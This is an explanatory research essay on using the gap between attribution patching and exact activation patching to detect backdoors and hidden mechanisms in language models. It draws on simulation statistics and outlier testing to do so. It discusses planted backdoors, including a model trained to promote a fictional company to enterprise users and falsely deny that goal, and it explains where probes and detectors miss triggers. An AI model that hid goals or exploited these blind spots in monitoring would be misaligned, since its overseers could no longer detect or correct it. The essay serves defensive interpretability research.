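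Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to switch its behaviour depending on the user. It recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users whom the system prompt describes as enterprise customers, and behaves normally towards free users. With enterprise users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials that it had this goal, and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest answers. With free users, it caught only 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-user mode may not believe it has the goal, so the denial might not count as a lie. In either case, a probe reads the network's current state, which contains little sign of the goal when the model is talking to a free user. Patching has an advantage over probes here because it could put the network into the other state, provided that the auditor finds the right change to make.

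Patching can also detect signals that a particular probe misses when the trigger is present. In much of the middle and later layers of Gaperon-8B, probes for French text classified the triggered activations as English, yet replacing those activations stopped the model from switching to French. A probe trained on triggered prompts might have found the signal, but training one requires knowing the trigger.

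### Ordinary skills have switches too

Many harmless abilities should produce a gap for the same reason that a backdoor should. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that gradually moving the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another barely changed the output for most of the way, then changed it sharply at a boundary. Untrained networks had no such boundaries, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts fell into different regions, so the boundaries seem to separate meanings. Where the output barely changes, the gradient is small, so a gradient-based approximation would underestimate the large effect of a patch that crosses the boundary. Nothing is hidden in these models, yet they show the pattern expected of a backdoor under the switch argument.

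These boundaries complicate the strategy of enlarging a patch until a gap appears. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured how far an activation can turn in a given direction before later layers respond strongly, and found that the distance depends on the direction. An auditor who keeps enlarging a patch can therefore expect to cross an ordinary boundary eventually, and sooner in some directions than in others. The gap at that point reveals a switch of some kind, but the auditor still has to work out what the switch does.

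Hidden behaviour may even use the same switches as ordinary behaviour. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that pushing a model from one language to another works better when the push is strong enough to carry activations over a boundary, so a change of language already works somewhat like a switch. In Gaperon-8B, the last layer handles the planted trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. A detector might therefore find a similarly large gap there on a triggered prompt and when a user simply starts writing in French. Mahmoud and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress, and they suspect this is because these backdoors rely on the model's normal machinery for refusing.

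### When the argument holds

For a switch to show up in the gap, the patched component has to come before the switch and the metric after it. The metric also has to respond to whatever the switch controls. For example, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" would not change in response to a security flaw in generated code. Patching that one component, or a group of components together, has to push the switch past its threshold. Finally, patches of the same kind on trusted inputs must rarely produce a similar gap in the same place.

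When the prompt contains the trigger, an ordinary replacement can meet most of these conditions if the component is broad enough to carry the whole signal. In Gaperon-8B, the residual stream at the last position is broad enough. But broad components also have the largest ordinary gaps. Without the trigger, the auditor also needs a direction to push in, and the directions that have worked so far came from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

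## What does the statistics of computer simulations teach about reading such gaps?

Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied similar pairs of computations, in which a fast one approximates a slow one that they trust. They have developed ways to judge whether the two disagree more than they should. They have also found that measuring a disagreement precisely is rarely enough to establish its cause, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to treat a gap as a sign of hidden computation.

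### Emulators and simulators

JUNE is a program that simulates the spread of Covid-19. Its inputs include how infectious the virus is and how far people keep apart, and its outputs include the number of people in hospital in England on a given day. Each run takes so much compute that nobody can try every combination of inputs. *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE* (Vernon, Owen and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses an emulator, a statistical model that is fitted to a limited number of runs and predicts the simulator's output for untried inputs. Emulators are typically several orders of magnitude faster than the simulators they imitate, and they give an uncertainty for every prediction.

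The emulator combines a broad trend, such as a simple polynomial in the inputs, with a local correction. The correction relies on similar inputs giving similar outputs, so the uncertainty is small near settings that JUNE has already run and grows with distance from them.

The emulator can differ from JUNE, and JUNE can differ from the epidemic. To measure the emulator's error at some setting, a researcher runs JUNE there and compares, without needing any hospital data. The difference between JUNE and the epidemic would remain even with the best possible inputs, because the program simplifies how people live and mix. Statisticians call that difference model discrepancy. If f(x) is the simulator's output, x* its best inputs, y the true number of patients and z the number that hospitals report, then

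y = f(x*) + model discrepancy, and z = y + measurement error.

Activation patching corresponds to the simulator, because it reruns the actual network, and attribution patching corresponds to the emulator. The gap between them is therefore an emulator error. When such an error is large, statisticians normally suspect the emulator. They would conclude that the simulator is less smooth or less simple than they had assumed, which isn't a sign of anything sinister.

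Unlike a proper emulator, attribution patching doesn't give an uncertainty for its estimates. From an estimate of 0.03 alone, we can't tell whether the exact effect is probably between 0.02 and 0.04 or could easily be 1. The reliability score is an attempt to provide this uncertainty, but it depends on the curvature at the starting point and misses a switch further along. A detector would have to learn the usual spread of errors from another source, such as the trusted set.

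### Cheap and expensive versions of one program

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of an expensive program with many runs of a simpler version. Their example was an oil reservoir simulator that came in two versions. They linked the two outputs like this:

expensive(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x).

The number ρ corrects a fast approximation that is too high or too low by a constant factor. The difference term δ is an unknown smooth function, independent of the approximation's output, that accounts for the error rescaling can't correct.

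The patching gap is simply the exact effect minus the estimate, which amounts to setting ρ to 1. Substituting the formula gives

gap = (ρ − 1) × estimate + δ.

Part of the gap may therefore come from a constant factor that applies to the whole network. In the small model that Syed and colleagues tested, the line relating exact effects to estimates had a slope of 0.531. If we take that slope as ρ and ignore any offset, a connection with an estimate of 2 should have an exact effect of about 1.06, so a gap of −0.94 would be normal. If its exact effect were instead 2, it would have no gap but would be unusual, because its effect would be 0.94 above the value predicted from the other connections. A detector that flagged only large raw gaps would flag the normal connection and miss the unusual one.

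Rescaling solves only part of the problem. Syed and colleagues' line fitted so poorly that most of the variation in exact effects would end up in δ. The estimate is also too small for some components and too large for others, so one value of ρ can't correct both.

### Checking an emulator on new runs

An emulator of a deterministic program usually reproduces its training runs exactly, so checking it on those runs doesn't show how accurate it is elsewhere. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) compares the emulator's predictions with new runs of the simulator. These runs should cover the whole region where the emulator will be used, since otherwise it may pass the check and still be wrong in an untested part of that region. Similarly, a trusted set with no triggers leaves inputs with triggers untested.

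For each new run, they calculate a standardised error:

(simulator output − emulator prediction) / predicted standard deviation.

If the emulator is sound, these errors behave roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution, so values above 2 or below −2 should be uncommon. The pattern of the errors helps diagnose what has gone wrong.

| Pattern in the standardised errors | Likely explanation |
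|---|---|
| One isolated large error | Chance, or a local problem that a few more runs nearby would confirm |
| Large errors with the same sign in one region | The broad trend is wrong, or the simulator behaves differently there |
| Large errors close to the training runs | The emulator relies too heavily on neighbouring runs |
| Many large errors with no obvious pattern | The emulator's overall uncertainty is too small |
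| Errors that are nearly all tiny | The emulator's overall uncertainty is too large |

A hidden switch would most likely produce the second pattern, but so would any ordinary part of the input range where the output changes faster than elsewhere.

Looking at errors one at a time can miss a failure. Errors at neighbouring inputs usually go together, because an emulator that is too high in one place tends to be too high next door. Bastos and O'Hagan take this into account with the Mahalanobis distance. If e is the list of errors and V is the matrix of variances and covariances that the emulator predicts for them, the distance is

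D = eᵀV⁻¹e.

(Many writers use the name for the square root of this quantity.) Suppose two errors each have a predicted standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Errors of 1.5 and 1.5 give D = 2.4, close to the expected value of 2. Errors of 1.5 and −1.5 give D = 45, because errors with such a strong positive correlation rarely differ this much. Neurons in the same layer often have patching errors of the same sign, so opposite signs among them might be more unusual than any single gap suggests.

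Bastos and O'Hagan tried the checks on a made-up simulator with two inputs, using 20 runs to build the emulator and 25 to test it. The individual errors looked fine. Their squares added up to 24.4, against an expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But the predictions were clearly wrong when taken together. Their Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, while the expected value was 25 with a standard deviation of about 12.

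To find the source of the large distance, Bastos and O'Hagan split it into uncorrelated pieces, each tied to one test run. The two largest pieces came from runs where the first input was 0.14 and 0.18, and neither run had stood out when they looked at individual errors. According to the simulator's formula, when the second input is close to zero, the output climbs from 3 to nearly 14 as the first input goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls gradually to about 10. The emulator did poorly here because it assumed the same smoothness everywhere and had too few runs in the steep part. They rebuilt it with all 45 existing runs plus five new ones, which brought the distance much closer to its expected value, though it was still too high.

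The method successfully found where the function was changing unexpectedly fast, even though the function was a harmless formula. A gap might do about as much in a network.

It is a matter of judgement how extreme a result must be to indicate a failure. According to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide that accompanies emulation software, practitioners commonly treat the outer 5% points of the expected distribution as suggestive of a failure and the outer 0.1% points as clear evidence of one.

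### Allowing for every source of error

History matching is a way of discarding simulator inputs that could not have produced the real observations. For each setting x, it calculates an implausibility:

I(x) = |emulator prediction − observation| / √(emulator variance + discrepancy variance + measurement variance).

Suppose an emulator of an epidemic model predicts 1,300 patients and hospitals report 1,000. The standard deviations are 60 for the emulator, 100 for model discrepancy and 30 for the hospital count. The combined standard deviation is about 120, so I, the gap divided by that figure, is about 2.5. If the researcher left out model discrepancy, the combined standard deviation would be about 67 and I would be about 4.5.

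Vernon and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 3, because any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. With that cutoff, the researcher in the example would keep the setting, but would wrongly reject it if they left out the discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification of dynamic earthquake rupture simulations* notes that discrepancy is the hardest of the three variances to determine. A low implausibility doesn't always indicate a good match, because large uncertainty also lowers it.

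For a patching gap, the researcher compares the estimate with a rerun of the network rather than an observation of the outside world, so only the emulator variance remains in the formula's denominator, and attribution patching doesn't provide that variance.

A single average doesn't adequately describe such gaps. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, studied a simple simulator of predators and prey. They first allowed for a rough discrepancy of 15% of the output, which narrowed 750 runs to 60 plausible ones. For each of the 60, they varied inputs the simulator normally holds fixed, such as the starting populations, and recorded how much the output changed. The spread differed so much over time and between settings that they thought an average would grossly oversimplify it. Patching errors vary at least as much, depending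 on the kind of component, the task and the source of the replacement activation.

### The simple machine

The best-known warning about interpreting discrepancies uses the example of a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the machine would do βx units of work, where x is the effort and β is its efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction wastes a growing share of the effort as x increases, so the machine actually does 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) units. At an effort of 4, it does 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6.

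Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used this example in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014) to test how well a researcher could recover β. The researcher's simulator is the ideal formula, which leaves out friction. O'Hagan's slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) give the estimates for a researcher who fits the formula to noisy measurements and ignores the discrepancy. Standard deviations are in brackets.

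| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data makes the researcher more confident of a wrong answer. In the last column, the true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and 17 standard deviations away after 91. The one estimate close to 0.65 is close by chance, and the agreement disappears as measurements accumulate.

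The obvious remedy is to include the discrepancy in the model. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) introduced the standard way to do this. With the scale factor that Chkrebtii (2018) includes in *Bayesian inference for computer experiments*, the model is

observation = ρ × simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here θ stands for the unknown settings, such as β, and δ is now the model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, and estimate it together with θ.

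For the simple machine, where ρ is 1, this gives accurate predictions within the range of the measurements, and they improve with more data. But the estimate of β becomes imprecise, stays imprecise with more data, and still misses the true value. Predictions far outside the measured range also fail.

The reason is that for any value of β, some δ fits the machine perfectly. At an effort of 4, the researcher can explain the 2.17 units of work as an efficiency of 0.65 with a loss of 0.43, or as an efficiency of 0.55 with a loss of 0.03. The same is true at every other level of effort. Statisticians say that β and δ are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not separate them.

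Knowledge about friction can separate them. With an efficiency of 0.55, δ would have to be about +0.07 at an effort of 1, so the machine would do more work than an ideal one. Friction can't add work, which rules out 0.55. O'Hagan builds in this sort of knowledge by requiring δ to be zero and flat at zero effort and to slope downwards after that. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a teaching page for nuclear physicists, similarly uses a δ that can grow with x, because there is reason to trust its model more when x is small.

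Later statisticians have not found a way to avoid such assumptions. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes from the 2014 paper that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) adds that the initial assumptions about δ can keep influencing the estimated settings no matter how much data the researcher collects.

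The gap isn't a model discrepancy, and a researcher can measure it without any of this trouble. The trouble starts with interpretation. Suppose a component has a gap of 2, and write

gap = ordinary part + hidden part.

A measured gap of 2 could be 2 from ordinary computation and 0 from hidden computation, or 0.3 and 1.7. Repeating the measurement gives 2 again, so it doesn't show which split is right. To claim that hidden computation contributed 1.7, the researcher has to know that ordinary computation would have produced 0.3 for this component on this input. A trusted set can show what ordinary computation produces on inputs that resemble the set. For an unfamiliar input, the researcher has to extrapolate, like someone who measured the machine up to an effort of 4 and has to predict what it does at 6, or well beyond.

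The analogy overstates the difficulty. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists ways to ease the problem, including using several outputs or several operating conditions. An interpretability researcher can similarly measure the gap with other metrics and prompts. Better still, the researcher can patch the layers between the component and the output, whereas the person studying the machine sees only effort and work. Researchers might then use the gap to decide where to look and other experiments to establish what is there.

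### What an exact patch can get wrong

So far, the exact effect has been the standard for judging the estimate. It correctly measures how the metric changes when someone replaces an activation, but researchers usually want to know how the network works when nobody interferes with it. The two can differ, much as the JUNE simulation differs from the epidemic it models.

One reason is that patching can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. It combines an activation from one prompt with activations from another, and real text may never produce that combination. Grant and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions routinely do this. Sometimes it is harmless because the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. Other times the patch activates a pathway that the network never uses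 on real inputs, and the researcher gets the expected answer for the wrong reason.

To find out whether anyone could detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of the planted units work like the switch in the earlier example. Each stays at zero until some pattern in the activations exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold just above the highest value on any of their test prompts, so the models answered those prompts exactly as before. Liu and Chen then ran 1.4 million interventions and compared the result of each with the pathways on and off.

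The natural check, measuring how far the patched activation lies from normal ones, failed on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she". Two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 at picking out the patches that succeeded only through a planted pathway, so those patches were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the patches that worked for the right reason. The Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.32 in one setting and 0.82 in another.

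*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), nevertheless uses the square root of that distance and flags anything above 2. That threshold also needs to be adjusted for the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation of 64 numbers lies about 8 from the mean, and an unadjusted threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation.

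Liu and Chen did better by forcing every downstream neuron to stay within its usual range for the answer the model gave, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unnatural. A more elaborate version recovered some of the loss, but not in every model.

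In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, so the problem seems minor for ordinary patches in those models, at least in the form this test can detect. It gets worse when a researcher searches for an intervention that works. Liu and Chen trained a method to find the best direction to swap within the activations. In models with planted pathways that the test could detect, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on the "he" or "she" task came mostly from those pathways. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on neurons outside their usual range when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that normally carry the answer.

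This is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger and tries to reach it by pushing activations a long way in some direction. A large gap might come from the backdoor, but it might equally come from a dormant pathway that no prompt can activate, and the gap would look the same in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises researchers not to depend on one intervention. A convincing case combines several, for example by showing that patching a component restores a behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold on new examples.

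When a component is removed, later layers may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer took over some of its function. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it came from the final layer normalisation, which rescales everything that remains, and part from small groups of neurons.

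Suppose a head adds 5 to the metric, and when a researcher removes it, later layers add back 4. The exact effect of the removal is −1, which understates the head's contribution. Whether the gradient-based estimate differs from the exact effect depends on how the later layers respond. If they always offset four fifths of any change, however small, the gradient includes that response, so the estimate is also −1 and there is no gap. If they respond only once the head's contribution has fallen a long way, the gradient doesn't include their response, so the estimate is −5 and the gap is 4. Ordinary self-repair can therefore create a large gap without any hidden mechanism.

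Backups can also hide a component from both methods. Suppose two heads each add 3 to a signal that turns on a backdoor, and the backdoor's effect on the metric equals the signal, capped at 2. With both heads active, the signal is 6 and the effect is 2. Removing either head leaves a signal of 3, which is still above the cap, so the effect stays at 2. The exact effect of the removal and the gradient estimate are both zero, so there is no gap, even though either head alone is enough to run the backdoor. A gap appears only when both heads are removed together, because the effect then falls from 2 to 0 while the gradient estimate is still zero.

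## How would a detector decide that a gap is unusual?

A detector would have to learn from trusted inputs how large each component's gap usually is and how much it varies. The following procedure is a proposal that combines standard statistics with methods researchers built for other purposes. It is not a published detector.

1. Choose the components, the metric and the replacement activations, and keep them the same for every prompt.
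2. Measure every component's gap on each prompt in a trusted set.
3. For each component, calculate the average gap (its usual gap) and the standard deviation (its spread).
4. On a new prompt, measure the gaps again, subtract each component's usual gap and divide by its spread.
5. Combine these standardised gaps into one score, and flag the prompt if the score passes a threshold.
6. Run further exact patches on the flagged prompts.

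The procedure needs only the trained model and a trusted set, which is what Keenan and colleagues assume a defender has.

Suppose two components produce these gaps on a new prompt:

| Component | Usual gap | Spread | New gap | Distance from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 5 spreads |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 spread |

B has the larger gap, but A's is far more unusual. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, B's gap is at least this far from its usual value on about a third of ordinary prompts, and A's on fewer than one in a million. Unusually small gaps count too. For example, a gap of zero for B would be 3 spreads below its usual value.

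The first step is harder for a monitor than for an interpretability researcher, who can design prompts in pairs and use one to supply replacement activations for the other. A user's prompt has no matching prompt. Johnston and colleagues had this problem when they computed attribution patching estimates for their detectors. One of their solutions was to replace each attention head's activation with that head's average. Their metric was the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, which suits yes/no questions. For open-ended text, a monitor could use the log-probability of the token the model ranks first. A head may never actually produce its average activation, so this replacement can distort the gap. But the monitor would use the same replacement for trusted and new prompts, so much of the distortion would already be in the usual gap.

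Exact patching accounts for most of the compute. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches of attention heads in Qwen3-8B in about 14 seconds on short factual prompts. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads takes about 10 seconds per prompt, and a trusted set of 1,000 prompts takes a little under three hours. Neurons take longer. Patching all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. Accounting for curvature with a five-step second-order correction was even slower, taking about 169 seconds for only 256 of those neurons. A detector like this could audit a sample of prompts, but it would be too slow to check every prompt a popular chatbot receives.

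### Do components keep the same gap?

The best evidence on whether usual gaps are stable enough to learn comes from Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026 to make attribution patching more accurate. Guided-AP patches a few components exactly, measures the errors in their estimates, and uses those errors to correct the estimates for the other components. Zhang and colleagues do not propose it for anomaly detection, but it works only if the errors follow patterns.

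The method makes 256 exact patches per layer on a single prompt. It uses 64 of them on a sample that includes components with small, medium and large estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every estimate it leaves unchecked. The other 192 replace the largest remaining estimates with exact values. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

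The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on Gemma's name task. A detector that measured gaps only for a shortlist of important components would similarly provide little information about the rest.

Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component over many prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact patches across 50 calibration prompts and averaged the errors for each head. They then added each head's average error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, without patching any of those prompts. The table shows how much this changed the error of the averages.

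| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Choosing a name | +5% | +52% |

The large reductions on factual completion show that some heads have gaps of similar size and direction across prompts. In the GPT-2 example, a detector would learn that large gaps are normal for the four components that accounted for 80% of the error, and would not flag those components just because their gaps were large. The reductions on subject–verb agreement are small enough that they could be due to chance.

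The 52% increase probably comes from how the researchers chose which heads to patch. On each calibration prompt, they patched the heads with the largest estimates, so they learned a head's error only from prompts where its estimate was large, and its error may differ on other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. For example, if the true average error is 0.10, a learned correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15, which is worse than no correction. A detector could avoid this bias by measuring every component on every trusted prompt, or by choosing components at random.

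These results are averages over 100 prompts, but a detector has to judge one prompt at a time. A component's average gap can be predictable even if its gap varies too much between prompts for any single one to stand out. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small vary across prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, while that of its attribution patching estimate was often larger than the mean.

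They did not report the spread of the gap, which also depends on how closely the two numbers move together:

spread² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the exact effect and the estimate, and r is their correlation. Suppose the exact effect averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The usual gap is 0.6. Its spread is 0.30 if the correlation is 0.8, and 0.67 if there is no correlation. With a threshold of 3 spreads, the gap would have to exceed 1.5 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. A hidden mechanism that added 0.5 to the usual gap would go unnoticed in both.

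### Too many components to check one by one

In a normal distribution, about 99.7% of values lie within 3 standard deviations of the mean. A detector that checks 1,000 independent, normally distributed gaps against that threshold will raise about 2.7 false flags per prompt on average, and about 93% of normal prompts will have at least one. Raising the threshold to about 4.4 standard deviations would reduce that 93% to 1%, and Component A's gap would still exceed it.

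Real gaps are correlated, since many neurons in a layer often have errors of the same sign. The average stays at 2.7 flags per prompt, but the flags bunch together, so some prompts have dozens and many have none. The detector could subtract the prompt's median gap from every gap, much as Guided-AP adds a median error to its estimates. This would remove the shared error, but also the evidence of any hidden mechanism that shifted most of the gaps together. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlations directly, but estimating them among 1,000 gaps requires well over 1,000 trusted prompts.

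Assuming a normal distribution is even less safe. Suppose a component handles a grammatical construction that appears in 2% of prompts, and its gap is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the others. Its usual gap is 0.02 and its spread is 0.14, so whenever the construction appears, the gap is 7 spreads above its usual value. With 200 such components, a normal prompt would trigger four of these flags on average. A threshold high enough to exclude them would also miss component A.

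Combining the gaps into one score reduces the number of tests, but the choice of score affects what the detector can find. An average over all components hides a single unusual one. If one gap out of 1,000 is 5 spreads from its usual value and the rest are typical, the average squared distance rises only from 1 to 1.024, well within its normal variation. The largest distance works better here because it rises from about 3.4 on a typical prompt to 5. But it would hardly change if a hidden mechanism shifted 100 components by one spread each.

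*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a detector for backdoored image generators, which produce a picture over many steps. The detector predicts each internal state from earlier ones and averages its prediction errors within short windows of steps. It uses the largest window average as the score, so that normal steps don't dilute a brief anomaly. A gap detector could similarly average the gaps within each layer and use the largest layer average. The image detector sets its threshold at the mean score on harmless prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

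Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that avoids this assumption. The researcher sets aside n trusted prompts that played no part in learning the usual gaps, scores them, and counts how many score at least as high as the new prompt. The new prompt's p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 trusted prompts score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every prompt with p at or below 0.01 wrongly flags at most 1% of normal prompts on average, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that new normal prompts come from the same population as the trusted ones. That average is taken over all the trusted samples a researcher might have drawn, so someone whose sample happened to have unusually low scores would get more false flags for as long as they used it. Bates and colleagues offer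 a stricter version that limits this risk but catches fewer anomalies.

With n set-aside prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 prompts are enough for a 1% threshold on one combined score. Testing 1,000 components separately with the same overall limit would require a threshold of about 0.00001 for each, and so about 100,000 trusted prompts. At the rate given earlier, measuring the heads in Qwen3-8B on that many prompts would take about 12 days. It therefore makes sense to combine the gaps before setting the threshold.

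### When anomalies are rare

When 0.1% of prompts are anomalous, even a false-positive rate of 1% makes most alarms false. In 100,000 prompts, a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal prompts, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are right. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

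precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Here p is the share of anomalous cases, TPR is the recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. In this example, FPR would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right.

The result depends heavily on p. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. At that rate, 89% of the example detector's alarms would be correct, instead of 8%. The benchmark's target is a precision of at least 70% with no more than 25% of bad cases missed, and the paper reports that none of the models tested balanced the two well enough for reliable use. Nobody knows the rate for hidden mechanisms in released models, and if a model has none, every alarm is false.

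A researcher can also control the share of flagged prompts that are false alarms by testing prompts in batches. Bates and colleagues prove that their p-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests. In a batch of m prompts, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k/m times the acceptable share of false alarms, then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. If the acceptable share is 10%, the procedure raises an alarm in at most 10% of batches that contain no anomalies. But detecting rare anomalies requires a large trusted set. To flag ten prompts out of 10,000 at the same 10% setting, all ten need p-values of 0.0001 or less, which is possible only with at least 9,999 set-aside prompts.

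Further exact patches could remove some of the false alarms. Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching in a similar sequence. They run a quick calculation on every component and a slower one only on those with a high reliability score. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 on that score caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components above a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, for 28% of the compute. So the first check can be imprecise if there is enough compute to run the second on everything it flags.

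In the example with 100,000 prompts, if the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 81 true and 50 false alarms remain, so about 62% of the remaining alarms are true. This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Repeating the same patch would not help because it would reproduce the same mistakes.

A researcher can take replacement activations from many different trusted prompts. If the gap appears with only one of them, that prompt may be the unusual one. The researcher can also move the activation in small steps and record the metric at each. A gradual bend suggests ordinary curvature, while a sudden jump suggests a switch. Ordinary skills have switches too, so the researcher should also apply the same patch to the trusted prompts most similar to the flagged one. If the jump occurs there as well, the detector has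 probably found a normal skill.

### Harmless changes that look like anomalies

All these thresholds assume that new normal prompts resemble the trusted set. A change of topic alone can break that assumption. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching's errors were about three times as large on factual completion as on the name task. A trusted set of name prompts would therefore make many factual prompts look suspicious.

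Even a change of wording may make an ordinary prompt's gaps look unusual. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to nouns, with prompts such as "The book on the table". They wrote 1,000 prompts from several sentence templates and identified the most important connections for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Prompts from the same group shared many of these connections, but prompts from different groups shared almost none. If the trusted set included only one group, an ordinary prompt from the other might produce unfamiliar gaps in many places.

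Méloux and colleagues found much more stability under paraphrasing. When they compared the sets of important connections from paraphrased datasets, on average 80% of the connections in at least one set were in both. But they averaged over many prompts before choosing the connections, which can hide differences between individual prompts. A detector's task is closer to the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

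Splitting questions by difficulty can also split them by answer. In the science dataset that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions, which they had not intended. A detector trained on the easy questions might flag the hard ones simply because its training data included very few cases of the model answering "false". One of their scoring rules, the local outlier factor, compares a new input with its nearest trusted neighbours instead of the overall average. This helps when normal inputs form several groups, but the trusted set still needs examples from each group.

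A model's settings can change even when the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines eight small language models at different levels of quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and different temperatures (how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens). Changing either setting could shift the distribution of scores enough to make thresholds from the original settings unreliable. Temperature would not affect a gap measured in logits, because it applies only after the model has computed them. Quantization changes the weights, so it could change the gaps.

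Retraining is another source of false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors in a model's weights. Two clean models scored 5% and 6% above its threshold because the researchers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They had measured the detector's false-positive rate on only one training recipe, and they now recommend a normalised score. A gap detector would probably have to relearn its usual gaps after every update to the model, which is also when a new backdoor could enter.

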